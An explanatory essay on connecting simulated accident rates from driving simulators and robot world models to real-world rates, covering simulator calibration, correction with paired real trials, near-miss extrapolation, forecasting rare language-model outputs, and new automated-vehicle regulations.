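Comparing two policies in the same scenes provides a similar check. If the old policy hits a pedestrian in 40 of 1,000 rollouts and the new one in none, the model can generate that collision, and the new policy probably makes it less likely, at least in the model. With 95% confidence, the new policy's collision rate there is below 0.3%, compared with about 4% for the old policy. The comparison is less informative if the new policy avoids the pedestrian by swerving into the opposite lane, because the tester then needs to know whether the model can also generate head-on collisions.

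## Connecting simulated accident rates to real ones

A collision rate from rollouts measures crashes in the simulator, and only real outcomes can show whether it matches the rate on the road. In *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021), researchers ran the same driving policy for five million drives of 400 metres in each of two traffic simulators. The policy never crashed in SUMO, a widely used program whose default traffic avoids accidents by design, but it crashed 276 times, or about once in 18,000 drives, in a simulator that imitated recorded driving. After five million crash-free drives in SUMO, the rule of three would put the crash rate below 1 in 1.7 million, about 90 times lower than the rate in the other simulator.

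Testers can connect simulated accident rates to real ones by fitting the simulator to crash records, repeating some simulated trials in reality, or extrapolating from near misses.

### A simulator fitted to one roundabout

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) simulates a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded the position and heading of every vehicle 2.5 times a second. A neural network trained on these recordings takes the last two seconds of traffic and predicts a probability distribution for the next movements of all the vehicles. The simulator, NeuralNDE, samples from this distribution every 0.4 seconds and can run for an hour at a time.

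The network reproduced ordinary driving well, but its simulated cars crashed far too often, whereas the video models Vista and GEM left out most of the crashes in the dashcam tests. The researchers blame the shortage of dangerous situations in the training data. Cars in a roundabout pass close to each other, so a small error in a predicted position can turn a safe pass into a collision.

A second network therefore corrects the movements. The team trained it to imitate a simple rule in which two vehicles about to collide repel each other along their directions of travel. Preventing every collision would make the traffic too safe, so a component called the conflict critic lets some happen. Whenever the predicted next step contains a collision, the critic accepts it with a certain probability and otherwise passes the vehicles to the correcting network.

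The researchers set the acceptance probability by trial and error. After each batch of simulations, they updated it with

new probability = old probability × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

If an acceptance probability of 1% produces 4 simulated crashes per 10,000 kilometres and the real rate is 1.21, the next batch uses 1% × 1.21/4, or about 0.3%. Once the total crash rate matches the real one, each type of crash gets its own acceptance probability. If rear-end collisions make up 20% of simulated crashes but 40% of real ones, the critic's acceptance probability for them doubles to 0.6%.

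In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types also closely matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. Because the team had tuned the simulator to match both the crash rate and the mix of types, the agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked. Better evidence comes from two statistics that the simulator reproduced even though the acceptance probabilities did not target them: crash severity, judged by the change in speed on impact, and how closely vehicles passed each other in near misses.

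The method needs a site with many recorded crashes. This roundabout has about 100 times as many crashes per mile driven as American roads on average, while a residential street with a parked van may go decades without one. The simulator counts any overlap between two vehicles as a crash, but drivers don't report every scrape to the police. If the real rate leaves out unreported scrapes, a simulator that matches it produces too few collisions.

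Yan and colleagues also simulated a roundabout in Germany, but checked only ordinary driving there. To test a larger network, they joined a roundabout to a four-way junction. The reference traffic for that test came from SUMO, a traffic simulator, so the test shows that the parts can work together but doesn't show that the crash rate would be right in a real town. They add that people may drive differently around an automated car, which the recordings can't show.

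Applying the method to video is harder. An acceptance probability can't exceed 1, so the critic can only remove excess crashes when the network generates too many. It could not fix a model like Vista, which seldom generates crashes. A tester could instead take a model trained on many crash videos and discard most of the crashes it generates, but would still need the real crash rate for the kind of scene being tested.

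A newer approach adds crashes by adding human errors. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) gives simulated drivers a probability pᵢ of making each kind of error i. The expected frequency of crash type k is then

Σᵢ Aₖᵢ × pᵢ

where Aₖᵢ, based on studies of what causes crashes, represents how much error i contributes to crashes of type k. An optimiser chooses the error probabilities that bring these sums closest to the real frequencies. Doubling an error's probability doubles its crashes only approximately, so the method alternates between simulating and refitting. It can make a type of crash more frequent, but only through errors that somebody has put on the list.

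### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A robotics laboratory rarely has years of accident reports, but it can repeat some of its simulated trials on a real robot. Prediction-powered inference uses these pairs to measure the simulator's average error and then corrects a much larger set of simulated trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate a policy's real success rate as

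(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ

The first sum covers n paired trials, where Yᵢ is the real result and fᵢ is the simulated one. The second covers N further trials run only in simulation.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 35 of 50 real trials (70%), and in 30 when the same trials are simulated (60%). The simulated rate is 10 percentage points too low. If the robot succeeds in 64% of another 1,000 simulated trials, the corrected estimate is 64% + 10% = 74%.

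The precision depends on how often the two results in a pair differ. If six trials succeeded only in reality and one only in simulation, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, compared with 13 points for the 50 real trials alone. The laboratory would need about 74 real trials to do as well without the simulator. But if eight trials succeeded only in reality and three only in simulation, the average error would still be 10 points but the margin would be 13, so the 1,000 simulations would have added no precision.

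Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a conventional physics simulator. They took a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and measured how well it handled about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, and the team needed over 25% fewer real trials. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in real trials was just over 20%.

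When the researchers left out one of that policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped. The other three positions were all fairly easy, and the simulator couldn't predict the small remaining differences in real performance.

Even with a useful simulator, extra simulations soon stop helping, because they don't make the estimate of the simulator's error more precise. The researchers ran up to 50,000 simulated trials and gained almost nothing after the first 5,000. The confidence interval is valid no matter how wrong the simulator is, as long as the paired trials are a random sample of the situations in the larger set. The experiment met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a different collection. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a later robot benchmark, meets it more directly by drawing all its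 environments from one distribution and randomly choosing which to test on the real robot.

When accidents are rare, the number of real trials severely limits precision. Suppose a simulator shows a collision in one trial per million, and a tester repeats 1,000 of those trials in reality without a collision. The measured error is zero, but the simulator could still miss a real collision in 3 of every 1,000 trials. The upper bound on the real collision rate is therefore about 0.3%. The 1,000 real trials alone would give the same bound, and adding more simulations doesn't lower it.

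### Why ranking policies is easier

Much of the evidence that world models predict real outcomes comes from comparisons of robot policies that fail often. Besides correlation, researchers report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they find the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of these, and average the results over all policies. A score of 0 means a perfect ranking, and 0.06 means a policy's worst ranking error involves a real difference of about 6 percentage points on average.

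In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind also used this measure to compare types of scene change. The team added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then rebuilt the edited scenes on a real table. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, although a correlation based on so few conditions is uncertain. As in the unedited scenes, the predicted success rates were too low. All five policies in this part of the study rarely succeeded with unfamiliar objects, which made them harder to tell apart.

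Later models agree with reality even more closely. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model predicted the success rates of six policies over 90 sessions each, with a correlation of 0.983 and a rank violation of 0.002. But the direction of the error varies between models. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that world models underestimated success before fine-tuning on the robot's own data. The baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) overestimated it, especially for weak policies, because they showed failed grasps as successes. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. An error of 7 points is small enough to separate a good policy from a poor one, but it is 700 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

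Even this kind of agreement takes more than good-looking video. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied seven video world models using 324,000 short rollout segments chained into long episodes. The most important factor was whether a model kept following the robot's actions over a long episode, rather than how realistic it looked over a short one.

A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its errors are large enough to ruin an estimate of how often a rare failure occurs. Suppose 1% of the trials that should succeed fail in the simulator. The table also shows how many real trials of each policy a tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

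| Real failure rates of two policies | Simulated failure rates | Real trials per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 40.6% and 20.8% | about 80 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.010% and 1.005% | about 470,000 |

The false failures barely affect the first pair. In the second, they make up almost all the failures the tester sees, and detecting the difference in simulation would take about 64 million rollouts of each policy. Common and rare failures can also have different causes. A model trained on thousands of examples of a cup slipping from a gripper may be unable to predict what happens when a child reaches for the same cup.

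### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so road-safety researchers use them to estimate crash rates. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

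This is the probability that a value already past the threshold exceeds it by more than y. The scale σ (sigma) measures how large typical excesses are, and the shape ξ (xi) determines how quickly larger ones become rare. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Extreme values are more common than this when ξ is positive, and the excess has a maximum when ξ is negative.

Studies of traffic conflicts often apply this to post-encroachment time, the time gap between two road users at the same spot. In a hypothetical example, researchers film a junction for 200 hours and find 400 gaps shorter than 1.5 seconds, a rate of about 17,500 near misses a year. The excess is how far a gap falls below 1.5 seconds, so a crash corresponds to an excess of at least 1.5 seconds. If σ is 0.15 seconds, the predicted number of crashes depends on ξ as follows.

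| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | none, ever |
| −0.05 | 1 in a million | one in 60 years |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | four in 5 years |
| 0.05 | 1 in 3,300 | 5 a year |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 17 a year |

With 400 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.05, so a best estimate of 0 is compatible with roughly the whole table. In a real fit, σ changes along with ξ, which narrows the range a little. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by filming for longer or by lowering the threshold to include more near misses, but the formula is less accurate for the milder conflicts that a lower threshold adds.

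More data won't help if crashes and near misses have different causes. Drivers who pass close behind one another have mostly seen each other and judged the gap. Suppose drivers looking at their phones cause another four crashes a year at the same junction, and ten near misses for each crash. In 200 hours, the camera would record about one of these near misses among the 400, so the fitted curve would hardly change.

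The definition of a near miss can also hide such cases. The 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving in and around Washington for two years, counted a near-crash only if avoiding the collision took a "quick, severe evasive maneuver", according to *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022). A driver who never notices a pedestrian and misses them by luck makes no such manoeuvre, although the same inattention could cause a crash on another day.

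A tester can fit the same curve to severity scores from unsteered rollouts, and may need fewer rollouts to estimate the model's crash rate. But the curve could predict crashes that the model never shows, for example because vehicles vanish just before impact. The roundabout network's crash rate was wrong even though its ordinary driving was accurate, which is another reason for caution.

### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

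Extrapolation is easier to check for language models, because researchers can generate enough outputs to compare a forecast with what actually happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a model on a few hundred queries and tried to predict how it would behave over tens of thousands. They mainly studied requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances.

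Each query has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every test answer is harmless, some queries have a higher p than others. The researchers turn each p into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. For the highest scores, extreme value theory suggests a straight line:

log(1/n) ≈ aψₙ + b

where ψₙ is the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger n.

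The line means that −log p is multiplied by the same factor for each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 1 in 22,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 1 in 3,000. Then −log p has fallen from 10 to 8, so the factor is 0.8. Multiplying by 0.8 again gives 6.4, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is e^(−6.4), or 1 in 600. For the riskiest in 100,000, it is 1 in 170.

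The researchers used tests on 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts were between a tenth and ten times the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were within that range. The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated it in 72% of cases.

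A driving tester could treat each starting scene as a query and each rollout as an answer, then use tests on 1,000 scenes to forecast how dangerous the worst of 100,000 would be. Measuring p would take more computation than it does for a language model, which can compute the probability of a specific answer in a single pass. The tester would have to generate many clips of each scene and count the collisions.

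The forecast would also apply only to the world model. Jones and colleagues predicted the behaviour of the same language model they had tested, on queries of the same kind. They didn't study what happens when users ask different questions. The larger query sets they made forecasts for were at most about a thousand times the size of the test sets.

### Simulation in the safety case

Developers who want approval for an automated car increasingly have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough for its intended use. Many base part of that case on simulation, because testing every situation on public roads is impractical and deliberately creating some of them would be dangerous. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* quotes Daniel Quirke of the British developer Wayve, who calls simulation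 the "core of any credible safety case".

Critics such as the safety engineer Philip Koopman stress the hazards that nobody has thought to simulate. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma and colleagues make a related point about learned models. If a model doesn't represent a hazard, neither better calibration nor a program that later scores its rollouts for risk can recover it.

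How much this matters depends on how many unknown hazards there are. Suppose an automated car has a dangerous failure once every 10,000 miles. These failures could come from 100 hazards that each occur once in a million miles, or from 100,000 hazards that each occur once in a billion. A developer who drives 10 million miles and fixes every hazard that appears will remove almost all the risk in the first case. In the second case, the developer will find and fix about 1,000 hazards, and 99% of the risk will remain.

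The developer can tell these cases apart by counting the kinds of failure that occurred only once, as in Good's formula. In the second case, nearly every failure is the only one of its kind. A simulator that includes only known hazards can't provide this count, so the developer has to get it from real driving.

Current regulations are compatible with both positions. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must combine virtual tests with track and road tests, and show that each test environment is credible and fit for its purpose. They must also have an audited safety management system and monitor their vehicles after launch.

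The rules set no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, quotes Japan's representative as saying that the drafts rely less on pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. An amendment proposed in June, listed under the site's *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. For a video model, such a document could state that developers have checked the model's braking behaviour against recordings but not its crash rate.

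In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments. It covers how the simulator performs, how its developers built it, and how testers use it. The use matters because the same simulator may be good enough to compare two braking systems but not to estimate deaths per mile. Manufacturers can submit the results as evidence under the UN rules, but they must still meet the rules' requirements. The first version may not suit generative models well, since Quirke hopes the standard will develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

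*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the new rules as a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology. The monitoring they require will at least make it possible to check some simulated rates. If a safety case predicts one injury crash per 5 million miles, a fleet that drives 50 million miles should have about 10. If it has 25, the prediction is almost certainly wrong. The same 50 million miles would provide little evidence about a predicted rate of one death per billion miles, because the fleet would most likely have no deaths even if the true rate were ten times as high.
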